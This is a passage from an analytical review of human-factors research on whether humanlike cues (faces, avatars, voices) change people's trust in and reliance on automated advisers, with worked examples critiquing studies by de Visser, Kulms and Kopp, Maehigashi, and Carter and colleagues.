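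Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015) reused a task in which people put private answers into an envelope and show their trust by how securely they close it. In the first study, 47 young men received oxytocin and 48 a placebo, without the experimenters knowing who had received which, and the earlier effect did not reappear. A preregistered repeat of the money game with 677 participants, published in 2020, found no overall effect on trust either. Statistical reviews of research on inhaled oxytocin have concluded that the studies are generally too small and that many of the published effects are probably not real.

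Even at face value, the 2005 and 2017 results don't match well. In Kosfeld's game, oxytocin raised trust in a human trustee but not in a computer, as Choi notes in *Scents of Trust*. In the 2017 study, it raised trust only in the avatar, not in the human or the computer. One possible reason is that trust in the human had no room to rise, but an effect found with one of three agents, in a field with this record, needs replication before anyone builds on it. More recent research measures the hormone that people's own bodies produce. Ayaz (2026), describing an experiment in which a humanoid robot made mistakes, refers to "oxytocin-linked vigilance", which is quite different from the idea of a trust hormone. His participants were also all young men.

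### How much lower expectations could explain

De Visser's three papers report that, with more humanlike agents, trust is better calibrated, falls less and is lower overall. These seemingly conflicting results can all occur if people expect less of a human than of a machine, and then learn from the advice in the same way whoever gives it.

Dzindolet and colleagues' students expected about 93% accuracy from a machine and 77% from a person, so those figures can serve as starting points. Suppose that the starting expectation carries as much weight as ten pieces of advice. After seeing *n* further pieces, of which *k* were right, a user's estimate of the adviser's reliability is:

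estimate = (10 × starting expectation + k) / (10 + n)

If an adviser gets 10 of its first 20 answers right, the estimate falls from 93% to 64% for the machine and from 77% to 59% for the person. If it gets all 20 right, the estimates rise to 98% and 92%.

| Adviser | Expected at the start | After 10 of 20 right | After 20 of 20 right | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 93% | 64% | 98% | 33 points |
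| Person | 77% | 59% | 92% | 33 points |

The user trusts the person less than the machine at both levels of reliability, as the men in the placebo group did. With the unreliable adviser, trust falls by 18 points for the person and 29 for the machine, which would look like trust resilience. The final estimate for the unreliable person is also closer to the true figure of 50%, so the user is better calibrated where the 2012 paper found the greatest benefit. But the user has not forgiven either adviser's errors or paid more attention to one than the other. The difference between good and bad advice changes trust by 33 points for both advisers, so sensitivity to reliability is the same.

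This can't be the whole explanation of *Almost Human*, however, because the advice there got worse gradually. Suppose each adviser first gets 20 out of 20 right and then 10 out of 20. Trust in the machine falls 19 points, from 98% to 79%, and trust in the person falls 17 points, from 92% to 75%. The falls are similar because the good advice at the start has brought the two estimates closer together. Lower expectations would therefore make trust only slightly more resilient in that design. A large difference between agents would need a further cause, such as real forgiveness or a failure to notice errors.

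The calculation shows why researchers should measure trust before the first piece of advice and again after people have seen the adviser at its best. If they measure the fall in trust only from people's initial expectations, an adviser that people expected little from will look resilient simply because it had less trust to lose.

### Four agents and 96 foreign words

In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tested whether the 2016 result replicates in language learning. For each of 96 foreign words, sixty participants guessed the meaning alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust, and then made a final decision. Recording the first guess separates people who changed their minds on the agent's advice from people who already agreed with it.

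Every participant received recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The reliability of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%. To vary familiarity, some participants watched a video that introduced the agents, and others did not.

Hapsari and colleagues predicted that humanlikeness would reduce the fall in trust. Trust did decline differently for different agents, but they found little evidence that trust in any of the agents was resilient. A significant interaction between agent and reliability means only that the four lines on the graph aren't parallel, which can happen in many ways. The prediction required a particular order, with the smallest fall for the most humanlike agent, and the data didn't support it.

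This is limited evidence against resilience, because the experiment should have revealed a large cushioning effect but could have missed a modest one. If the researchers divided the words equally, each participant saw six words for each agent at each level of reliability, which makes 360 decisions per combination across the 60 participants. The margin of error for comparing how much reliance on two agents fell between two levels of reliability is then roughly 10 percentage points. Differences between people in how they react to the agents would widen that margin, and an analysis using all four levels would narrow it.

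The design also differed from the original in several ways, any of which might have hidden a real effect. Someone who has watched one adviser decline from perfect to useless may well expect the next to do the same, and lose trust in it sooner whatever it looks like. With only six words, a drop from 100% to 67.5% reliability amounts to two wrong answers, which gives people little chance to notice it. People may also have firm ideas about what a computer can do with vocabulary. But de Visser and colleagues had claimed that humanlikeness belongs in any general theory of how people trust agents, and an effect that disappears with a change of task and a few more advisers would be a poor basis for that claim.

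### When it helps to keep trusting

The usual argument for resilience is that it prevents disuse. People who abandon an aid after it makes a mistake or two lose the good advice it would have given them later, so a design that keeps them from overreacting helps them.

The argument works well for an aid whose reliability drops and then recovers. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone, and an aid is normally right 90% of the time but only 40% of the time during a bad run of ten answers. A forgiving user follows the aid 60% of the time during the bad run and 80% of the time over the next 90 answers. An unforgiving user follows it 30% of the time and then 40%. Following the aid instead of their own judgement changes a user's chance of being right by the aid's reliability minus their own. On average, the forgiving user therefore gets 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 fewer answers right than the unforgiving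 user during the bad run, and 90 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 10.8 more afterwards.

The same willingness to forgive does harm when the aid keeps getting worse. The next example uses Hapsari and colleagues' four levels of reliability, with an equal number of questions at each. The user is the same as before and is right 60% of the time alone. The amounts of reliance are invented.

| Aid's reliability | Wary user follows | Loyal user follows | Wary user's accuracy | Loyal user's accuracy |
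|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 67.5% | 50% | 70% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 57% | 55% |
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 54% | 42% |
| Average | 45% | 60% | 67.7% | 64.6% |

Staying loyal to the aid gains the user only 1.5 points at 67.5% reliability, where the aid is still a little better than the user. Once the aid is worse than the user, loyalty loses 2 points and then 12. By definition, resilience appears after an aid has got worse. If reliability only falls during an experiment, most of the effect of resilience therefore comes when the advice is least useful, and the experiment can hardly show any benefit from it. To test the argument fairly, researchers would have to let the aid recover, as Rieger and colleagues did in their X-ray study, and see whether people who worked with a humanlike version came back to it sooner.

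Law, Følstad and van As (2022) studied customer-service chatbots in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*. A conversational breakdown damaged people's trust, but the damage didn't carry over into the next task. They describe this as support for trust resilience, and their results challenge the idea that humanlikeness affects trust. Recovery on a new task is the useful kind of resilience, and here it seems to have depended little on how humanlike the chatbot was.

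Another argument for humanlike aids is that they keep people engaged. Someone who finds an adviser more like a companion may pay closer attention to it and so notice its errors sooner. This would explain the better calibration in the 2012 paper. But it is hard to reconcile with resilience, because a user who notices more errors should lose trust faster. Both could hold if attentive users rejected wrong answers one by one while keeping a good opinion of the adviser in general, though average trust can't show whether they do.

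Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, doubt that a face could bring about such a lasting improvement. They think people learn to use an aid well by learning to predict its errors, and its appearance doesn't help them do that. They predict that an attractive face will raise expectations and trust ratings at first, but that the effect will fade as experience corrects those expectations. They cite a study in which novices placed more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they better understood what the robots could do. They also predict that trust in a highly reliable aid will be brittle when its errors come as a surprise, so designers who worry about disuse could also tell users where the aid tends to fail.

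Culley and Madhavan (2013), in *A note of caution regarding anthropomorphism in HCI agents*, warned that people may trust humanlike agents more than the agents' abilities justify. Their note is only three pages long, so the strength of its warning depends on evidence from other work. The 2016 experiments strengthen it, since they suggest that the extra trust can persist as advice gets worse. The 2017 placebo results weaken it, because the humanlike agents there received less trust to begin with. But the warning could still hold if people are too slow to give up on a humanlike aid that has started to fail, even if they don't trust such aids more on average. An average over a whole session can hide that delay.

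### Seeing a face and believing in a person

The computer, the avatar and the human differ in more than how humanlike they seem. The avatar adds humanlike cues to a machine, while moving from the avatar to the human also changes what participants believe the adviser to be. If participants think the advice comes from a person, their forgiveness shows how people treat other people, not how they treat a humanlike aid.

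A linear trend across the three advisers can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose trust falls by 50 points for the computer, 50 for the avatar and 30 for the human. The avatar's face has made no difference, yet a straight line through the three points slopes downwards, and a researcher could report that trust falls less as humanlikeness increases. With equal groups and equal spacing, the slope depends only on the computer and the human, so it would be the same if the avatar had lost 10 points or 90. The comparison between computer and avatar matters most to anyone designing an aid.

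Believing that an adviser is a person probably matters in its own right. Chugunova and Sele (2020, *We and It*) reviewed over 110 experiments on how people interact with machines and concluded that people behave more rationally and respond less emotionally towards automated agents than towards humans. Ratings of an adviser's goodwill, embarrassment at contradicting it and sympathy after it makes an error might all depend on believing that it is a person.

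Humanlike cues have had weaker effects when people know the aid is a machine. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an imaginary nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Simple humanlike features didn't raise trust in the aid or make it seem more human. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how a truly humanlike machine would affect trust, though it fairly tests the simple additions that designers are most likely to make. According to Carter and colleagues' summary of a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, giving an aid a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variation in both rated trust and behaviour. Making the face more realistic explained about 1% of the variation in ratings and none in behaviour.

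A humanlike appearance sometimes raises trust even when everyone knows that the adviser is a machine. In the second experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), 423 people identified targets in a simulated drone mission with advice from one of three robots that differed in humanlikeness. People trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. The robots disagreed with participants at random, so the extra trust had no benefit. But people deferred to all three robots in most disagreements and became less accurate as a result, so appearance explained only a small part of the overtrust.

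Researchers could separate the effect of an adviser's appearance from the effect of believing it is human by varying both. They would show some participants an adviser with a face and others one without, then tell half of each group that the adviser is a person and the other half that it is a program. Varying reliability as well would show whether appearance or belief affects how people respond to worsening advice. Rieger and colleagues varied only the description of the adviser, and Kopka and colleagues only the picture. Elson, Derrick and Merino point out in *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust* that people find it increasingly hard to tell intelligent systems from human partners. Where users can't tell, the results for the human agent may also apply to a machine, but they don't apply to a diabetes app with a cartoon doctor, because its users know that it is an app.

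## Good and bad advice in a cooperative puzzle

In Kulms and Kopp (2019), *More human-likeness, more trust?*, participants worked towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual agent or a human agent, which gave them good or poor advice. The more humanlike the agent was, the more participants said they trusted it, but whether they took its advice depended only on how good the advice was.

So in this task there was no sign that humanlikeness raised reliance on bad advice or made people respond less to its quality.

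The task comes from a framework for studying trust in computers that Kulms (2018) developed in his doctoral thesis, *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation*. A person and a computer agent solve a two-dimensional puzzle together, rather like a shared game of Tetris. Each has to build on the other's moves, so either partner's incompetence affects both.

### Nine offers of help from Sam

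Kulms and Kopp's *The effect of embodiment and competence on trust and cooperation* describes an earlier experiment with the puzzle, in which 55 people each played three games with an agent. In every round, the agent took one of two blocks and left the other for the participant, and both placed their blocks on the same board. The two players always earned the same number of points, and their scores doubled if they filled a target number of rows, which rose from four to six over the three games.

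Some participants played with a plain computer and others with "Sam", a virtual person beside the board who blinked and breathed but made no other gestures. Three times per game, the agent offered to suggest where the participant's block should go. Participants could decline to look, or look and then decide whether to follow the suggestion. Using a program that worked out how to fill the board, the agent suggested either the most efficient placement every time or the least efficient one, which left gaps.

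On average, people adopted 4.44 of the nine suggestions when they were good and 0.85 when they were bad. Of the suggestions they agreed to look at, they took about 84% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. The difference is very large, but a bad placement leaves a visible hole in the board, so people can reject it without forming any view of Sam. A face therefore has little chance to mislead them in this puzzle. Each participant also received either all good or all bad suggestions, so people who had seen one or two bad ones could have rejected the rest without judging each one.

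Sam did affect behaviour at the start. People who played with Sam asked to see their first suggestion at offer 1.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who played with the plain computer. They could not yet know whether the suggestions were any good. Over all nine offers, they declined to look at about one fewer than the computer group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kulms and Kopp conclude that a virtual agent helps people accept advice initially, but that the effect doesn't last. They suggest putting critical decisions at the beginning to make use of the extra trust. That seems unwise unless the designer already knows the advice is good, because users know least about its quality at the beginning.

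On five-point scales, the agent scored higher for both competence (3.29 versus 2.33) and trustworthiness (3.35 versus 2.60) when its suggestions were good than when they were bad. Kulms and Kopp report no effect of Sam on either rating. In this experiment, the humanlike cue briefly changed behaviour but not the ratings, which is roughly the opposite of the 2019 result. That later study also included a human agent, which may account for much of the rise in its ratings.

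The experiment had only 13 or 14 people in each of its four conditions, too few to show much about whether Sam changed how strongly people responded to advice quality. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 1.7 adopted suggestions for that change, almost half of the 3.6-suggestion gap between good and bad advice. Taking the suggestions also did not measurably help the players reach their target, so they had little to lose by ignoring a good one.

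### A partner that takes up to 20 seconds

A second study also reports that humanlikeness affected ratings but not behaviour, as in the 2019 puzzle. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 100 people online to identify emotions in photographs of faces, with a partner they believed was an AI, a robot or a human. For each of 40 photographs, the partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant then chose whether to answer or leave it to the partner. Reliance was the share of photographs left to the partner.

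There was no real partner, and the waiting times were random. People who handed over a photograph saw neither the photograph nor the partner's answer, so they couldn't learn how often the partner was right. The study can therefore compare trust with reliance, but it can't show whether either follows reliability.

Participants rated the human as more humanlike than the AI or the robot, which they rated about the same. Maehigashi and Yamada therefore combined the two machines and used regression to compare them with the human. The coefficients (β) are in standard deviations, which allows a rough comparison between effects on a seven-point rating and on a percentage. Having a human partner predicted higher trust (β = .16, p = .01) but did not significantly predict reliance (β = .12, p = .07). Maehigashi and Yamada concluded that humanlikeness influenced only trust.

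The two coefficients do not support "only". A p-value below .05 means that an effect at least this large would be unusual if the true effect were zero. It doesn't compare one effect with another. The coefficient for trust is just significant and the one for reliance just misses significance, but they differ by only .04. From the published figures, the 95% interval is about .04 to .28 for trust and −.01 to .25 for reliance, so nearly all the plausible values for one are also plausible for the other.

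To claim that the effects on trust and reliance differ, the researchers would have had to test the difference itself. If the two estimates had independent errors, the standard error of the difference would be about .09, more than twice the difference. The errors are probably correlated, because the same people supplied the ratings and the choices, which would make the comparison more precise. But even with a correlation of .9, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The data are compatible with equal effects on trust and reliance, and also with a sizeable difference between them.

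The effect on trust is doubtful. The regression treated 120 averages as independent, one for each waiting time in each of six groups of participants. But the researchers had assigned people to partners, and each person contributed to 20 of those averages. After the researchers excluded 11 people who never chose the partner, 89 remained. Average trust was 3.66 out of 7 for the human, 3.72 for the AI and 3.30 for the robot. If the analysis counts people instead of averages, the human's advantage over the two machines combined is about 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

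The human also scored slightly below the AI, so any advantage the human had over the machines came from the robot's low ratings. Yet people handed over 28% of photographs to the robot, compared with 22% to the human and 19% to the AI. The human's share is slightly below the average for the two machines, which is hard to reconcile with the positive coefficient for reliance. People chose the partner they trusted least most often, which suggests a mismatch between trust and behaviour, though not the one the paper reports.

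### Twelve right answers, then twelve wrong ones

In an earlier experiment with the same three kinds of partner, participants saw the partner's answer to each of 36 problems before entering their own (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022, *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*). They had either mental arithmetic with two-digit numbers to do or photographs of facial expressions to classify. Every partner got the first 12 right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust before starting and after every four problems.

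Before the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the human. They also trusted it more during the first 12 problems, across both tasks. When the wrong answers began, trust in the AI fell further than trust in the human, and from then on trust in the two did not differ significantly. The perfect-automation view predicts this pattern.

Trust in the AI started higher and so had further to fall, but this may not fully explain the result. By the formula in the previous section, 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones would lower trust by about 15 percentage points for a machine and 14 for a person. Such a small difference would be hard to detect, so the result hints that people were more forgiving of the human. The evidence is weak, though, because the overall test of the declines barely reached significance.

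Maehigashi and colleagues say that trust in the robot was not similar to trust in either the AI or the human, but settled between them. However, the significant differences they report are between the AI and the human. The robot's average may well have been in the middle, but without a significant difference from either partner, we can't conclude that trust in it was distinct from both. They also suggest that humanlike features might suppress both overtrust and undertrust. But a steep fall in trust may be justified after a run of wrong answers.

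This experiment could have tested reliance well by counting how often people copied each partner's 12 wrong answers, but the researchers published only overall accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between partners. An average over all 36 problems can hide copying, because a person who follows the partner more gains on the 24 right answers and loses on the 12 wrong ones. The researchers also removed participants whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the easy arithmetic task, someone who copied all 12 wrong answers would have scored at most 67%, so this screening may have removed the worst cases of overreliance.

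Across these experiments, humanlikeness raised ratings in one, had no reported effect on them in another, and was associated with lower initial trust in a third. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* compares interactions with agents and with humans. People showed comparable behavioural trust in both, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly, but the evidence for equal ratings was weak, so a modest difference remains possible. Earlier meta-analyses had found that humanlike features raise trust ratings, but many of their studies asked people to judge agents they had never interacted with. That would fit Carter and colleagues' prediction that the effect of a face fades with experience.

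### Why ratings and behaviour might differ

If the split in the 2019 puzzle is real, one explanation is that trust ratings partly measure liking. The trustworthiness scale in the Sam experiment included the words "good", "honest" and "well-intentioned". People could rate a pleasant agent highly on all three without thinking its next suggestion was more likely to be right. In Kulms's experiments, too, trust in computers depended partly on how warm they seemed.

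Even two questionnaires about trust can give different results. After the waiting-time task, participants rated their partner on words such as "reliable" and "competent". These ratings did not correlate significantly with the trust participants had reported during the task when the partner was an AI (−0.11) or a human (−0.16). The correlation was 0.40 when the partner was a robot.

Another explanation is that people's experience of the advice matters more than the agent's appearance. Sam's effect on the first request fits this, since people hadn't yet seen any suggestions. In *Performance rather than reputation affects humans’ trust towards an artificial agent*, Becker, Spannagl and colleagues had 253 people play a cooperative Tetris game with a virtual agent, and varied its reputation and how well it played. Reputation changed the trust people reported before the game, but as the title indicates,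 performance had more influence. Reputation differs from a humanlike cue, but both give people an expectation they can check against experience.

However, feedback doesn't always cancel the effect of appearance. Users of the diabetes app got feedback after every question, but the doctor's photograph still increased their reliance score. They couldn't check a suggestion about diabetes at a glance, the way people can check a block on a board.

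The behavioural measure may also be too coarse. Adopting a suggestion is a yes-or-no choice, so a face that makes someone slightly more inclined to accept one will often not change the choice. In the Sam experiment, the number of good suggestions adopted had a standard deviation of about 2, so a study would need over 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points in adoption. But coarseness can hide only small effects. In Maehigashi and Yamada's study, where reliance was also a yes-or-no choice, waiting time affected reliance (β = −.72) almost as strongly as trust (β = −.73).

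Researchers could test these explanations by asking users how many of an adviser's next ten answers they expect to be right, and by recording each decision in order. The table shows the effects these explanations predict for a humanlike cue.

| Explanation for the split | Expected number of right answers | Reliance before any feedback | Reliance after much feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings capture liking | No change | No change | No change |
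| Feedback outweighs the cue | Rises at first | Rises | No change |
| Behavioural measure is too coarse | Rises | Rises slightly | Rises slightly |

Researchers could also test a group that never receives feedback. If feedback is what normally removes the cue's effect on reliance, the effect should last in this group. To detect the slight rises in the last row, they would need many more decisions or a graded measure, such as how far people move a numerical estimate towards the adviser's.

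These causes could also operate together. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes mixed results from experiments on humanlike qualities. In one, presenting an adviser as human affected whether people accepted its advice, but only when the analysis controlled for how competent the adviser seemed. In another, people trusted humanlike chatbots more when they were warm than when they were competent, and the reverse was true for machinelike chatbots. If people look for different qualities in humanlike and machinelike advisers, a single trust score may not mean the same thing for both.

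### Measures that can reveal overreliance

Even a well-powered behavioural experiment can miss overreliance if it doesn't distinguish following bad advice from following good advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were, eight how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched answers after seeing its advice. None of these measures separates the good advice people followed from the bad.

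Their review sets out eight possible outcomes of a decision, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are each right or wrong. The most informative cases are those in which either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both, and two measures use only these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often the person ends up right when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person stays right when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Low relative self-reliance means that people are abandoning correct answers for bad advice.

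An invented example shows what the simpler measures miss. Four people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Each person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 10. Only the advice is right on another 20, and only the first answer is right on the last 20. People change their answers only when the AI disagrees with them.

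| User | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Agreement with AI | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 70% | 70% | 25% | 75% |
| Ben | 15 | 15 | 90% | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Cara | 15 | 5 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Dev | 5 | 15 | 80% | 60% | 25% | 25% |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but Ben gives up three times as many correct answers. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore find no effect if a humanlike cue made people who behave like Ana behave like Ben. Cara and Dev agree with the AI equally often and switch equally often, but Cara gains from the advice while Dev loses from it. Measuring only agreement or switching would not detect a change from Cara's pattern to Dev's.

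Thirteen of the 22 studies measured overreliance more directly, by how often people's final answers were wrong when the advice was wrong. This measure is much better than overall agreement, but it can include mistakes people would have made anyway, as can Dzindolet and colleagues' measure of misuse. The relative measures avoid this by leaving out cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong.

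By these standards, the Sam experiment shows how often people followed bad advice, because it kept separate counts of the good and bad suggestions they adopted. It did not record where participants would have put the block on their own. Some who adopted a good suggestion may have been planning that move anyway, though few people can have been planning the worst available move. The waiting-time experiment can't show overreliance, because the partner gave no answers that could be right or wrong.

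Recording a first answer may also change what people do next. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, or making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that helped people rely on AI more appropriately. One way to do this is to ask people to commit to an answer first, as 20 of the 22 studies did in at least some of their experiments. People who consult a humanlike aid before forming their own view may therefore be easier to mislead than participants in such experiments.

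## A ship-recognition aid whose voice signals doubt

A humanlike cue can show people which advice is wrong only if it changes when the advice is wrong. The doctor on Pak and colleagues' diabetes app smiled the same way beside good and bad suggestions, which makes her a decorative cue, one unconnected to whether a particular piece of advice is right. An informative cue tends to change with whether the advice is right, as when someone's voice rises over an answer they aren't sure of. Carter and colleagues tested both kinds in one experiment, using a ship-recognition aid that had a face or no face and spoke in one of three tones.

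Whether a cue is informative depends on how the designer uses it. The same rising tone can be informative in one aid and only decorative in another, and a warning light can be informative without being humanlike.

### Trust as the ability to predict errors

Carter and colleagues ran the experiment to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. Their model defines trust more narrowly than usual, as a person's confidence that they can predict when the machine will fail. A user forms an expectation of how the aid will perform based on their understanding of it and the current conditions. They become more confident about predicting it next time if it performs as expected, and less confident if it doesn't. Each result also adds to the user's understanding, so predictions should improve with practice.

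According to the model, everything else known to affect trust, including reliability, works only by helping people predict errors. A user who knows that an aid is right 90% of the time knows how many mistakes to expect, but not when to expect them. The apologies in de Visser and colleagues' experiments look like a counterexample, because they helped to preserve trust without telling anyone when the next error would come. The model's claim can hold only under its own narrow definition of trust.

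For the ship-recognition aid, the model predicts that a face won't help people tell good advice from bad, even if it raises their trust ratings at first. A voice that rises and falls at random should work no better than a monotone. A voice that rises only when the aid is wrong should improve people's judgement and their confidence in the advice they accept, and these gains should grow with practice. If people trusted whatever sounded human, both inflected voices should work better than a monotone.

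### SAM and the 96 ships

The researchers analysed data from 93 undergraduates, after excluding five for failing attention checks or taking over two hours. Each student looked through a simulated periscope at 96 ships, one for every combination of two classes (warship or merchant), eight headings, two ranges (near or far) and three levels of visibility. An aid called SAM named each ship's class and heading. The student could accept the answer, or reject it and enter the class and heading by hand. Feedback followed immediately.

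SAM gave the right answer for half the ships. It was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and never right in fog. Each wrong answer had either the wrong class or the wrong heading, but not both.

Some students saw SAM as a robot's face, which 50 online raters had picked from ten as the most competent and trustworthy. Others saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They all heard the same man's voice, altered to sound slightly robotic. In the monotone version, it had no inflection. In the random version, SAM spoke one randomly chosen part of each answer in the rising tone of a question and the other in the falling tone of a statement. In the informative version, the tone rose on whichever part was wrong and fell on everything that was right.

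| Version of SAM | Rated humanlikeness | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) | d′ overall | d′, first 16 ships | d′, last 16 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera eye | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.17 | 2.87 | – | – |
| Robot face | 1.46 | 4.93 | 5.36 | 3.06 | – | – |
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 | 1.63 | 2.13 |
| Random inflection | 1.65 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
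| Informative inflection | 2.02 | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 | 3.16 | 3.85 |

The d′ scores measure how well people separated SAM's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers would accept about 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones at a d′ of 2.06, and about 99% and 1% at a d′ of 4.54.

### Reading the Bayes factors

Carter and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, instead of p-values. For the d′ scores of the face and the eye, the Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of no difference, so the results were 3.7 times as probable if the picture made no difference as if it made one. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no difference at about 79%. Someone who initially thought an effect three times as likely as no effect should put that chance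 at about 55%. On the scale the researchers use, a factor below 3 is barely worth mentioning, 3 to 10 is "substantial", and anything over 100 is "decisive".

A factor of 3.7 is fairly modest support for the claim that a face has no effect. If the groups were equal in size, the published standard deviations imply that the face's effect on d′ was between about −0.3 and +0.7. The face could therefore help or harm slightly, but either effect would be much smaller than that of the informative voice.

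The Bayes factors for pairs of voices are too large to take literally. The paper gives 1.3 billion for the difference in confidence between the informative and monotone groups. With about 31 people per group and the published averages, a standard calculation gives a figure closer to 10. The most likely reason for the gap is that the researchers split the session into six blocks of 16 ships and these comparisons treated each person's six scores as coming from six different people. That would also exaggerate the evidence that the random and monotone voices are equivalent. The paper gives a factor of 8.3 for no difference in confidence between those two, but the standard calculation can't go much above 4 with groups of this size. The overall tests of the three voices, which allowed for repeated scores from the same person, still favour an effect by about 9 million to one for d′ and 32 to one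 for confidence.

The informative group's overall d′ of 4.54 is also puzzling, because it is higher than the group's average in both the first block (3.16) and the last (3.85). If 4.54 were the average of all six blocks, the middle four would have to average about 5.1, and performance would have to fall sharply at the end. More probably, it was calculated from all 96 ships together. The usual adjustments to error-free scores allow a higher maximum d′ with 96 ships than with 16. The random group's overall score is also higher than its averages in those two blocks. The block averages are a safer guide to the size of the effect. By that measure, the informative group led the others by about 1.5 at the start and about 2 at the end, which is still a very large advantage.

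The evidence for the prediction about practice is weaker than the paper suggests. The informative group's d′ rose by 0.69 between the first and last blocks, with a Bayes factor of 16.7 in favour of improvement. The monotone group's rose by 0.50, with a Bayes factor of about 1, which is no evidence either way. Carter and colleagues conclude that practice helped only the informative group, as the model predicts. But 0.69 is not much more than 0.50, and their direct test comparing the changes in the three groups favoured no difference by about nine to one.

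### More trust in an aid that was no more reliable

SAM was right half the time in every condition, yet people trusted it more when its voice was informative. The extra trust was justified, because an aid that marks its own errors is more useful than an equally reliable aid that doesn't. Users can take the good half of its advice and do the rest of the work themselves. The usual threshold of about 70% reliability for a useful aid rests on the assumption that users can't tell good advice from bad.

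The random voice makes the ratings harder to interpret. Its average of 4.90 falls between the monotone's 4.55 and the informative voice's 5.39, and the Bayes factors for both comparisons are close to 1. Inflection that carried no information may have raised rated trust a little, even though it did not improve people's judgement. The questionnaire also covers how well people understand the system, and that understanding should improve when the voice signals the system's mistakes.

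In the informative group, people who were better at separating right from wrong answers also trusted SAM more (correlation 0.57). There was no such link in the random group, so trust ratings there did not indicate who was using SAM well.

### Errors that anyone could have predicted

The monotone and random groups had a good deal of information to help them predict SAM's errors, although in the model they have none. The researchers report that SAM was right about 67% of near ships and 33% of far ones. Combined with its record in clear conditions, haze and fog, those figures imply that in haze it was always right about near ships and always wrong about far ones. Visibility and range together therefore predicted every error. The researchers had also warned all the students that SAM had trouble in haze and more in fog, especially at far range.

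Someone who accepted every answer in clear conditions, rejected every answer in fog and tossed a coin in haze would accept 40 of the 48 right answers and 8 of the 48 wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.93. The monotone and random groups scored 2.06 and 2.16, so they may have done little more than follow the warning, although they could also look at the ships themselves.

People could have worked out everything the informative voice told them from the picture and the feedback. The voice saved them that work by turning a rule about two features of the image into something they could hear at once, which is useful in a real control room. So the experiment shows the value of making information easy to use, but it doesn't show that people are helpless without an aid that expresses doubt.

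### What the face could have changed

Students who saw the robot's face rated SAM no more humanlike than students who saw the camera. In a follow-up, 17 other people rated both pictures and found the face far more humanlike. Carter and colleagues think this questionnaire detects a difference only when people have something to compare a picture with. That is plausible, but the students saw only one picture, so for them the face may hardly have made SAM seem more human. If so, the result resembles that of Cockram and colleagues, who also found that simple humanlike features did not make an aid seem human.

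The face looked the same throughout, so even a very lifelike one could not have shown people which answers were wrong. It could have affected d′ only indirectly, for instance by making people pay more attention. The random voice is a better test of that idea. Listeners found it more humanlike than the monotone but were no better at catching SAM's errors. This counts against the claim that humanlike cues improve calibration by keeping people engaged, at least over a half-hour session.

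The other two claims about humanlike cues remain unresolved. The face could have made people readier to accept all of SAM's answers without changing d′. Carter and colleagues don't report how often each group accepted wrong answers. They also don't report acceptance separately for clear, hazy and foggy conditions, which would have shown whether the face made people respond less to changes in SAM's reliability. The finding that appearance had no effect therefore covers discrimination, rated trust and confidence, but not overreliance.

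A more recent experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), did measure reliance. It compared panels of AI advisers with and without a humanlike presentation and found no significant difference in how much people relied on the advisers or in how accurate people's decisions were.

Every version of SAM also had a man's name and a human voice. Carter and colleagues borrowed these features from a study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in which people reported more trust in an automated car that had a name, a sex and a voice. The experiment had no nameless or silent SAM for comparison, so it can't show whether those features mattered. The paper concludes that humanlike design has negligible impact unless it communicates something useful, but its evidence covers one picture and one kind of inflection, added to an aid that was already somewhat humanlike.

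### Training and a perfect signal

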